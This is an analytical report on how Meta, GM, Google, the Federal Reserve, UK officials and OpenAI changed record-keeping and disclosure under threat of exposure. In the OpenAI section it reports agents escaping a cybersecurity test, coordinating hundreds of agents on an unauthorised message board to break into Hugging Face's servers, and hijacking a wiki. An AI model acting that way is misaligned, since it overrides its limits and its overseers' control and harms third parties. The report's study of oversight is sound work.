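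The court linked the improvements to the period of the lawsuit and did not mention the leak, so although they look like deterrence, the leak may not have caused them. This is consistent with Sattizahn's testimony that in six years only the fear of losing control, either of its finances or to an outside regulator, had made Meta do the right thing.

Savage said that Meta builds safety features when outsiders are watching, knowing that few people will use them, and then advertises them as proof of responsibility. Sattizahn recalled that only 2 to 10% of users had adopted the VR parental controls. Default settings avoid the problem of low adoption because they protect teenagers who never look for them.

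Meta may have become both safer and more secretive, much as Banerjee, Hu and Kim's model of leaks would predict. It could show a court its new accounts for teenagers, but only a few employees knew about a cancelled study of children's ages.

### The New Mexico judgment

Unlike the others, the New Mexico case reached a verdict. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set penalties of $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million towards addressing it.

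Biedscheid's judgment contains no finding that Meta suppressed, altered or deleted research. This doesn't clear Meta, because the case was about harmful product design and what the company told its users. He did find that Meta had failed to disclose the risks adequately.

He relied partly on Meta's own studies, some of them from after the leak. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and another from June 2023 reported that teenagers had worse experiences than adults. So at least some researchers were still studying harm to teenagers and recording unwelcome results well after the alleged clampdown. Sattizahn and Savage mostly described VR, where Meta may have controlled research more tightly than at Instagram.

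The judgment also shows why a lawyer might advise against such studies. The state used Meta's research to show what the company knew about teenagers, and it would have had less evidence if Meta had done less research. But internal studies can also help a defendant. Meta included the 2022 presentation among its own exhibits, perhaps because it showed that the company had been looking into the problem.

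Meta publishes reports on how much content breaks its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that these reports reflect what Meta can detect, not how often users encounter suicide content or sexual exploitation. The judge agreed that the reports did not adequately inform the public. User surveys can measure such encounters more directly, but Sattizahn said lawyers had cut back this kind of research.

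Some of the court's orders reduce what Meta could gain by not studying problems on its platforms. Meta must keep giving outside researchers access to data about its platforms, and university oversight boards will decide who qualifies and which methods are acceptable. Outsiders could then find problems even if Meta refused to study them. Meta must also report the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material, at the start and then at least once a year, and raise that rate by at least 5% over five years. This creates a small duty to keep records, because Meta has to measure the rate to report it.

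Millstone's owner had to accept an independent monitor, but the judge refused to appoint one for child safety at Meta because the state had been too vague about what the monitor would measure. The judgment also still lets Meta's lawyers decide which internal studies go ahead and what the reports say.

### How the restrictions produced new evidence

Much of what the public knows about Meta's restrictions comes from people who worked under them. Sattizahn and Savage belonged to the small group that still had access to sensitive research, and they disclosed the controls on that research as well as its results. Sattizahn recalled lawyers asking researchers whether they would want to testify publicly if the work became public. By the time of the hearing, a leak had also revealed an internal document that allowed Meta's AI chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

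The lawyers' advice itself created records. All four disputed documents exist because researchers repeated that advice to each other and the software they used to write their studies kept earlier drafts. In May 2026 the federal court again upheld the privilege for messages about the slide deck but ordered Meta to produce the deck's original version, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that in August another federal judge refused to broadly block a former researcher from testifying about conversations with Meta's lawyers, though she questioned whether his work was relevant.

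As Sanchirico would expect, Meta could not restrict its research without involving the researchers, and some of them kept evidence. But Sattizahn said that colleagues who shared his concerns either left or stayed quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Savage worried that her testimony would bring more restrictions on those who remained.

Whistleblowers also can't disclose results that nobody collected. Savage told the senators that children in VR commonly met bullying, sexual solicitation and assault, but she could not say what percentage of children experienced them because Meta had not let her do the research.

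## General Motors, Google and the Federal Reserve: what people write when records may be exposed

Meta faced a leaker and a wave of lawsuits within about a year, so it is hard to tell which made the company more guarded. At General Motors (GM), Google and the US Federal Reserve, the pressure came from lawsuits, regulators or the scheduled publication of transcripts. These cases show how people treat records they expect outsiders to read, and whistleblowers often depend on such records. But because whistleblowers played little part in them, the cases can't show the effects of whistleblower laws.

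### Ten years to recall a switch

In February 2014, GM began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while driving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. The recall eventually covered about 2.19 million vehicles in the United States, according to the *Consent Order* (2014) between GM and the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

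GM engineers had known about the stalling since the first of these cars went into production, so the company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas blamed a series of individual and organisational failures over a decade (*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, 2014). He told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

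### Meetings without notes

Despite all those documents, GM had little record of some of its most important discussions. A number of employees took no notes at all at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to a passage of the report quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Valukas found no evidence that anyone had formally banned note-taking. Employees had passed the instruction to one another for years, until it became an "urban myth" that people still obeyed.

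A belief like this is hard to correct because there is no policy to repeal. A law against ordering staff not to take notes might have changed nothing at GM, because nobody could find such an order.

The lack of notes probably also made it harder to establish who was responsible. The switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and Valukas could not identify anyone who had made the decisions. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. Minutes with names and deadlines would have made it easier to catch people doing this, so some attendees may have preferred meetings without notes, whatever the lawyers thought.

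Some GM employees were reluctant to raise safety concerns, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Some worried about delaying a new vehicle, and a few mentioned fear of retaliation.

### The words GM told engineers to avoid

GM's advice on how to write was explicit, unlike the supposed ban on notes. NHTSA attached to its order slides from a GM training session on 31 January 2008. In them, GM told engineers that "there really aren't any secrets in this company" and asked them to imagine their words in a major newspaper or on television. The slides also reproduced an embarrassing DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial, so GM clearly had lawsuits in mind.

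The slides listed dozens of "judgment words" to avoid, from "deathtrap" and "Kevorkianesque" to "safety" and "serious". They also suggested substitutes:

| Word to avoid | GM's substitute |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition or matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Bad | Below specification |

Some of this advice would improve an engineering report. One of GM's examples of a useful comment came from a driver whose windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes. That is more useful to an engineer than "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen", which GM gave as an unhelpful comment. The slides also told engineers to make sure somebody dealt with any risk they identified.

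But GM's legal duty also depended on the words "safety" and "defect". Once a US carmaker decides that a vehicle has a safety-related defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days. An engineer who writes that a switch "does not perform to design" may be describing such a defect, but a colleague reading the report has less reason to think of a recall. When NHTSA (2014) announced the order, it criticised GM for explicitly discouraging words such as "defect" and "dangerous".

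GM had also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language, such as "This is a safety and security issue". In the same slides, GM blamed past recalls partly on engineers' failure to recognise the "buds of problems", so it wanted staff to notice problems early but describe them in other words.

GM's habit of careful wording was evidently older than the 2008 slides. CNNMoney reported that GM's product investigators had removed the word "stall" from a 2005 bulletin to dealers about the ignition switch. The deletion made a dangerous fault sound like an inconvenience. Because it came before the slides, they can't explain the early mistakes over the switch.

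### How GM missed the connection

The missing notes and cautious wording contributed to GM's larger failure to combine what its employees knew. In 2004 and 2005 the engineers who investigated the stalling did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" also disabled the airbags. They treated the stalling as a matter of customer satisfaction and debated whether a repair was worth the cost. Valukas explains that one of the committees that considered the repair included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that somebody would notice effects on other systems, but nobody connected the stalling to the airbags.

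In 2006 the engineer who had approved the original switch approved a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators later saw far fewer airbag failures in cars from the 2008 model year onwards and could not understand why, since the records suggested that they all had the same switch. When they asked the engineer, he said he had never changed it. Fortune (2014) quotes the report's conclusion that his decision to keep the old number misled investigators for years.

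This is the clearest case of a missing record delaying the recall, but Valukas does not attribute the missing record to legal advice or the custom of taking no notes. A rule requiring a new part number for every change to a part would have helped only if someone had checked that engineers followed it.

In other cases GM had the record but failed to use it. A state trooper's report that linked the switch to the airbags was in the company's files from 2007, according to MPR News. Valukas told the Senate that GM staff had not made full use of the company's databases. By 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and suspected the switch. An outside lawyer had also warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages for ignoring the problem, but the investigation still made little progress.

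GM's lawyers knew about many of the crashes because they settled the claims. According to ACC Docket, a publication for in-house lawyers, the report's criticisms of them included missing patterns, failing to take important safety issues to more senior lawyers and tolerating delays. A legal department that hears about every serious crash is well placed to spot a defect, but only if it also treats the claims as evidence about the cars.

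Fear of lawsuits had led GM's staff to write less, but it was also through a lawsuit that they learned what was wrong with the switch. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done in years of investigation. Even then, GM took another ten months to begin the recall. According to NHTSA, a GM team met on 17 December 2013 without agreeing to report the defect, and did not meet again until 31 January.

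### How far to trust the Valukas report

GM commissioned the Valukas report, and General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014) said the report revealed "no conspiracy or cover-up". The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that he had produced "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It complained that he had left out material showing GM's senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, and that he had ignored reports of deaths and injuries that GM filed with the government, which revealed the danger as early as 2004.

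If the group is right about the senior managers, GM failed less because engineers lacked information than because managers didn't act on it. Valukas left questions of credibility and criminal guilt to the authorities. His account of the missing notes is easier to trust because it embarrassed the client that paid for it.

### GM's new duties

GM admitted that it had reported the defect late and paid $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. That is about $16 for each recalled car. It also had to pay $7,000 a day for answering some of NHTSA's questions late. Penalties of this size would hardly deter a large carmaker from concealing a defect, so the other terms of the NHTSA order matter more:

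- GM must train employees to document their work properly, encourage them to discuss defects, and expressly disavow the kind of advice in the 2008 slides.
- It must maintain a process for employees to report safety concerns and enforce its ban on retaliation.
- It may not put off a recall meeting because it has yet to find the exact cause of a defect or a remedy.
- For one year it had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue under consideration in cars already on the road.

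Most of the order lasted three years, but the first three duties continue beyond that. The monthly list is unusual because it covered issues that GM had not yet classified as defects, so the company could not avoid reporting an issue by describing it mildly. It could still have kept an issue off the list by never considering it.

GM also made its own changes. Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure* (2014) reprints a speech in which chief executive Mary Barra told staff about a "Speak Up for Safety" programme to encourage them to report concerns. GM added 35 safety investigators and reorganised how it made safety decisions. Fifteen employees left over the affair, and GM disciplined five more.

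GM completed the three-year order in 2017, but meeting its terms doesn't show that engineers began to take notes again. Their belief that they shouldn't take notes had lasted for years without a written rule. It could also have persisted after a speech, particularly as the lawsuits that made people cautious had multiplied.

### Google's lawyers and vanishing chats

Google's practices were more systematic than GM's. A course called "Communicate with Care" taught employees how to write about sensitive business. The US Justice Department, which sued Google in 2020 for monopolising internet search, said that the company had trained staff to copy a lawyer on such messages, label them privileged and ask for legal advice. The lawyers often did not reply. Google also told employees to avoid phrases such as "crush" or "kill" the competition, much as GM discouraged the word "defect".

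Copying a lawyer into an ordinary business message does not bring it under attorney-client privilege. It still makes the message harder for opponents to obtain, because they must find it on a list of withheld documents and then persuade a judge that it was never privileged. Many of the lawyers involved at Google had given no advice, unlike in the Meta dispute, which was over advice that lawyers had given.

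Google's internal one-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned the "history" setting on. A company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. Google told the employees concerned to keep relevant chats but let each of them decide which chats were relevant, and many kept the setting off.

Three federal judges criticised these practices but treated them very differently:

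| Case | Judge's view of the records | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games' case over Google's app store (James Donato, 2023) | Google meant to deprive its opponents of the chats | Google paid its opponents' costs for raising the matter, and the jury could assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google |
| Search (Amit Mehta, 2024) | Google went to surprising lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail | No penalty, but a warning that other companies should not rely on employees to preserve evidence |
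| Advertising technology (Leonie Brinkema, 2025) | Google systematically disregarded the rules on evidence and misused privilege | No penalty at that stage |

Google lost on major antitrust claims in all three cases. Mehta thought penalising the missing chats would not change his conclusions about liability, and Brinkema did not need to assume anything about them because the surviving evidence was enough. These are reasonable ways to decide a case, but they do little to deter concealment. A company that destroys evidence and loses anyway may face no extra penalty for the destruction, and if the destruction works, it may win. In the worked model, an added penalty for concealment changed the lab's choice only when it was large and likely enough.

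We also can't tell from the outcome how much the practices helped Google, because nobody can read the deleted chats. Mehta noticed that the search case lacked the blunt messages about crushing rivals that had damaged Microsoft in an earlier antitrust trial, and he thought Google had trained its staff rather effectively not to write such messages.

Google answered that it had produced millions of documents, that employees mostly used chat for casual conversation, and that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve the rest. A company has ordinary reasons to delete casual messages, such as protecting privacy, but those reasons are much weaker for messages it is legally required to keep.

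In February 2023, while Donato was still considering the matter, Google stopped letting employees with a duty to preserve evidence turn off their chat history. The New York Times reported in 2024 that employees in one chat had responded by forming a WhatsApp group. If many did the same, some conversations would have moved out of Google's records because of the change.

### When the Federal Reserve's transcripts became public

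No one can say how staff at either company would have written without the threat of lawsuits, because neither ran an experiment. The case of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is closer to an experiment. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates at eight meetings a year. Staff had taped these meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 most members learned that staff had typed up the tapes and kept the transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect it to treat future ones the same way.

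Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In economic theory, committee members who expect outsiders to judge their expertise may prepare more thoroughly (discipline) but may also avoid standing out (conformity).

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, and analysed each meeting's discussions of the economy and of policy separately. Members arrive with prepared views on the economy, but when they discuss policy they have to respond to the chairman's proposal and to each other.

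The study compares newer members with more experienced ones, as well as the years before and after 1993. The before-and-after comparison alone could mislead, because the economy also changed and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly. Publication should affect newcomers more, because a member with 20 years at the Fed already has a reputation. A recession or a change in editing should affect both groups.

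The last two columns of the table show how much more a newer member changed than a colleague with 20 more years' experience, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| | All members, economy | All members, policy | Extra change for newer members, economy | Extra change for newer members, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |
| Words spoken | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
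| Separate statements | No clear change | -16% | No clear difference | -34% |
| Questions | No clear change | -29% | No clear difference | -52% |

Members brought more figures and gave longer speeches, but during the policy discussion they asked fewer questions and interrupted each other less. Both changes were largest among the newcomers, as the theory predicts.

Hansen and colleagues also measured what each member talked about, using a program that sorts words into topics such as inflation or trade. Newer members began to cover a wider range of topics than their experienced colleagues in the discussion of the economy, which suggests that they had done more research. Newer members covered a narrower range in the policy discussion. The researchers also used the topics to estimate how likely a member was to go along with Greenspan's proposal, and this likelihood rose by 3.5% more for newer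 members.

### Did better preparation outweigh conformity?

Hansen and colleagues think it did, because newer members' topics became better predictors of what others would talk about later. Newcomers' influence on the committee within a meeting rose by 2 to 7% relative to veterans, depending on the measure, and their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 2 to 12%.

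The result for influence within a meeting is more convincing than the result for influence on the next meeting. Newer members had begun to talk more like everyone else in the policy discussion, and a member who sticks to the committee's usual topics will seem to predict its next discussion without having persuaded anybody. The within-meeting measure is less open to this problem because it compares what a member says about the economy with what others later say about policy, and newer members had become less like their colleagues when discussing the economy. As the study acknowledges, influence over topics doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates.

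The evidence for better preparation also has a weak point. To check their method, the researchers reran the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no significant effects, which is reassuring, but the estimated increase in newer members' use of numbers when discussing the economy was about 48%, the same as after the real change. That estimate is too uncertain to count as a finding, but it suggests that some of the later increase could be noise or an older trend. In the policy discussion, the 1990 estimate went the other way, so the evidence there is better.

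The evidence for conformity is stronger for questions and statements than for open disagreement. The estimated effect on disagreement stayed about the same size but was no longer significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used a record of who had voiced disagreement, which another researcher had compiled by reading the transcripts.

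### A tape that members could not switch off

Staff recorded every meeting, so Greenspan's colleagues could not respond as GM's engineers or Google's employees did. They could change what they said in meetings but could not prevent a record of it. They might still have moved the real discussion outside the meetings. Greenspan did visit the other governors in their offices beforehand to explain his views, and nobody transcribed those conversations.

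Hansen and colleagues found little sign that discussion had moved outside the recorded meetings. Their main results became stronger when they looked only at the presidents of the regional Fed banks and left out the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan. The committee also held fewer telephone conferences on monetary policy, with 16 in the years before the change and five in the years after. These figures would not include private calls between individuals.

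The Bank of England tries to keep the benefits of publication without the conformity. In 2015 it agreed to publish transcripts of the second day of its interest rate meetings, with an eight-year delay. Members debate freely on the first day, which the Bank does not publish, and read out prepared statements on the second. This protects half-formed ideas and still makes members defend their conclusions. A rule for frontier labs could similarly distinguish between the results of a safety test, which an auditor needs, and an engineer's early guesses about what they mean. But GM shows the risk of leaving early discussions out of the record, because its engineers wrongly decided in such discussions that stalling was not a safety issue.

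### Freedom of information in Britain

The UK's Freedom of Information Act has let anyone request documents from public bodies since 2005. Politicians have often complained that it stops officials from writing frankly. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London examined this supposed chilling effect and found little to support it. Rosenbaum (2010), a BBC journalist, reported that they regarded it as a myth.

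Hazell gave a more qualified account to Lord Burns, who was leading a review of the Act. The UK government's *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015) records that the researchers had interviewed 100 people for a study of central government and 20 more for the information regulator. They looked for less thorough advice, less frank discussion among ministers and poorer official records. Ministers strongly believed the Act had a chilling effect. Officials were more balanced and knew the public was unlikely to request any particular piece of advice. Hazell had found no strong evidence that the Act was to blame, and thought tighter budgets and the change to electronic files had also made records worse.

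The UCL researchers found that the quality of advice had not suffered, but that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself, according to Kingsley Napley's *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*. An official may still warn a minister in person that a plan is dangerous, but the file may not mention the warning. But some officials became more serious about keeping records, as the researchers recalled in Civil Service World's *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*.

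All of this evidence comes from what people said about themselves. Officials have reason to deny that they keep poor records, and ministers who dislike the Act have reason to exaggerate the damage. Documents can't easily settle the matter either. Local Government Lawyer describes a 2015 case in which a tribunal had criticised a government department for giving no concrete examples of the chilling effect. On appeal, Judge Jacobs called this reasoning irrational, because careful officials don't leave written evidence of their caution. He was right that a lack of examples doesn't disprove the effect, but this also means a department can claim the effect with little evidence.

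The British and American findings may differ partly because the likelihood of exposure differed. A British official could expect most memos to stay unread, while a member of the Fed's committee knew that the whole transcript would be published. For most documents at an AI lab, whistleblower exposure is closer to the British case, but employees are most likely to disclose the lab's worst test results.

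### What the organisations lost

Only the Fed study measured changes in behaviour against a comparison group. It found that committee members gave better-prepared speeches but questioned each other less, so they had fewer chances to find mistakes in each other's reasoning. The study did not measure whether they missed more mistakes as a result.

The evidence for GM's habit of taking no notes comes from what employees told investigators. The habit surely made it harder for later engineers to find out what earlier ones had considered and why they had rejected it, but Valukas did not estimate how much sooner good notes would have led to a recall. The unchanged part number and GM's failure to use information it already had explain more of the delay.

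The judges in Google's cases could infer from its chat settings, employee training and surviving messages that the company was avoiding a paper trail. They were not trying to find out whether this made Google worse at its work. An employee who wants to know why a colleague made a decision last month can't consult a chat that disappeared after a day. Assange's idea of a "secrecy tax" implies that this hurt Google's work, though perhaps only slightly if its engineers recorded their technical decisions elsewhere.

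In Britain, the loss mostly affects later officials, who may inherit files that omit the frankest advice. Hazell's interviews suggest that this sometimes happens, but they don't establish how often, or how much of it the Freedom of Information Act caused.

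## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

Employees have exposed OpenAI's conduct several times since 2024, and the company's responses fit both deterrence and defensive secrecy. It withdrew contracts that kept former employees quiet, and it let outsiders investigate its worst known safety incident. It also closed off parts of its research to most staff and fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling information. Exposure almost certainly hastened the change to the contracts. Security, competition and legal trouble explain the other changes at least as well as exposure does.

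### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned and which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. About a week later OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and had already started to change the paperwork. Even if it had, the speed of the reversal strongly suggests that the story had some effect. A spokesperson later confirmed that the company had removed the terms from its departure process, according to Whistleblower Network News.

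In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

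The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI, summarises an August letter in which Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for records of its changes to the agreements and of any SEC investigation. SEC rules had long barred companies from impeding reports to the agency, so OpenAI's lawyers had reason to rewrite the contracts even without a news story.

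OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy promises protection from retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. A spokesperson had said in July that the company already had a whistleblower policy, so public pressure may have done more to get the rules published than to change them.

Exposure also corrected a false statement by OpenAI's partner, Microsoft. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote in a 2024 letter to Altman that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft denied this until a former OpenAI employee disclosed it.

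It is less clear that exposure changed how OpenAI tested its models. Grassley's letter cited a report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 release date, despite employees' concerns. A spokesperson told the Press Herald (2024) that the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful. Two years later, two employees reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the executives reportedly answered that slower testing would delay the release of the models. If both reports are accurate, two years of public criticism did not remove the pressure to test quickly. It is also harder to prove that tests were rushed than that a contract contains a particular clause.

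### Information tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted its staff's access to new algorithms and products, a practice known inside the company as "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, employees could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to it. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers, used fingerprint checks at some doors and blocked unapproved outgoing internet traffic.

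The company's reason was the threat of foreign spying. It tightened security further after DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires only those answers, which any customer can get, so the tents would not have prevented it. DeepSeek's success still showed how valuable OpenAI's methods might be to a thief.

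The timing doesn't show whether the purpose was security or defensive secrecy. OpenAI was using the tent around o1 before DeepSeek's release, in the same year as the exit agreement scandal. But o1 was a new kind of model that rivals would have liked to copy.

The other two tests, who lost access and what happened to the records, suggest a security motive. The tents excluded everyone outside a project, and the Financial Times did not report that OpenAI singled out people who had raised objections. Moving technology to an offline computer also keeps the records intact. Meta, by contrast, said it restricted access because of leaks.

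A tent can hide a safety problem whatever its purpose. How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI admitted enough safety staff to each tent, which outsiders don't know.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident and let three outsiders examine its internal records: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how the agents planned the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack.

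OpenAI's decision to let METR in is good evidence of openness because the findings were embarrassing and no law required it. But *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators only six days, which drew criticism at the time. OpenAI also reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

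Members of Congress complained about another omission. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI about the break-in, and its reply of 31 August didn't mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months earlier, Constantin reported. The warning seems to have been justified, since new monitoring software flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when OpenAI later replayed the incident. The employees had used internal channels, as OpenAI says it wants them to, but executives did not act on the warning.

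### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A week later, the three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company.

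OpenAI announced the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out, as Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported. The two sides disagree on several points:

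| Point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | Korbak was told that the way he communicated with METR was the reason. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation | It has not linked the firings to METR, and says the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Contact with other safety groups | Balesni was told that he spoke to them too much. He says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets | All three broke its information policies more than once |
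| The executive's email | Wang had permission to use the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | It has not discussed the email in public, but says the three broke rules on accessing information as well as handling it |
| The alleged leak | None of them gave The Information its September story about designs that would make models harder to monitor. The story hurt their own work | It reportedly suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, but has not specified what leaked |
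| A memo to the board | They heard a rumour that they had shared one, but nobody at OpenAI raised it with them | It has given no details |
| How OpenAI explained itself | Korbak heard his reason orally, without details, and received nothing in writing | It has not published the findings of its investigation |

OpenAI's accounts appear in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and the reports above. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes the suspected leak of model designs.

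Korbak says OpenAI gave him no written reason for his dismissal. Without a document, outsiders have only his memory of the conversation. OpenAI could publish whatever it gave him, if anything, but it may have ordinary reasons not to. US employers seldom have to explain a dismissal, and a written explanation can become evidence in a lawsuit.

Constantin reported that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Many people use this setting for privacy, but a company looking for a leak would find it suspicious. Some of the contact was probably legitimate, because Greenblatt had been one of the three Hugging Face investigators. If the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what they contained.

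Much of the dispute is about how clear OpenAI's rules were. OpenAI calls them clear, but the researchers write that the company was developing policies for the investigation "in real time" and that they followed the working norms of the period. Both accounts could be partly true if written rules existed but managers seldom enforced them while the investigation was urgent. The company could settle this point fairly easily by releasing the rules in force in August.

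The circumstances don't settle OpenAI's motive either. Police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company a security reason to enforce its rules more strictly. But the firings came about five weeks after METR's embarrassing report, and two of the three people had helped investigate the incident. Wang's case fits a simple crackdown on contact with METR less well, since the reason she heard concerned an inbox. Evidence of whether OpenAI treated staff outside the safety teams the same way for similar breaches would help clarify its motive.

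The law probably did not protect the three. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that Californian law covers disclosures to the government or within a company, but not disclosures to private safety organisations. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't cover that last kind, and did not say whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

### What colleagues may conclude

The firings could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Wang wrote that colleagues would learn that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". An employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke can't be sure of not breaking it too, so the safest course is to talk to outsiders as little as possible.

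OpenAI tried to prevent this. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, a research leader told staff that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included setting out exactly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would probably reassure staff more than a general promise.

Little evidence exists so far on whether employees have become quieter. By July, before the firings, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, so many were willing to disagree openly. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would suggest a chilling effect, though employees might also decline because OpenAI had met some of their demands. No regulator looks for signs of fear among staff at AI labs, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

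### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access might matter. Outsiders usually tested a model shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

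By early December OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. On 16 November, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) reached the same conclusion about the pilot as a whole in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

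The limits on talking to staff matter most for whistleblowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

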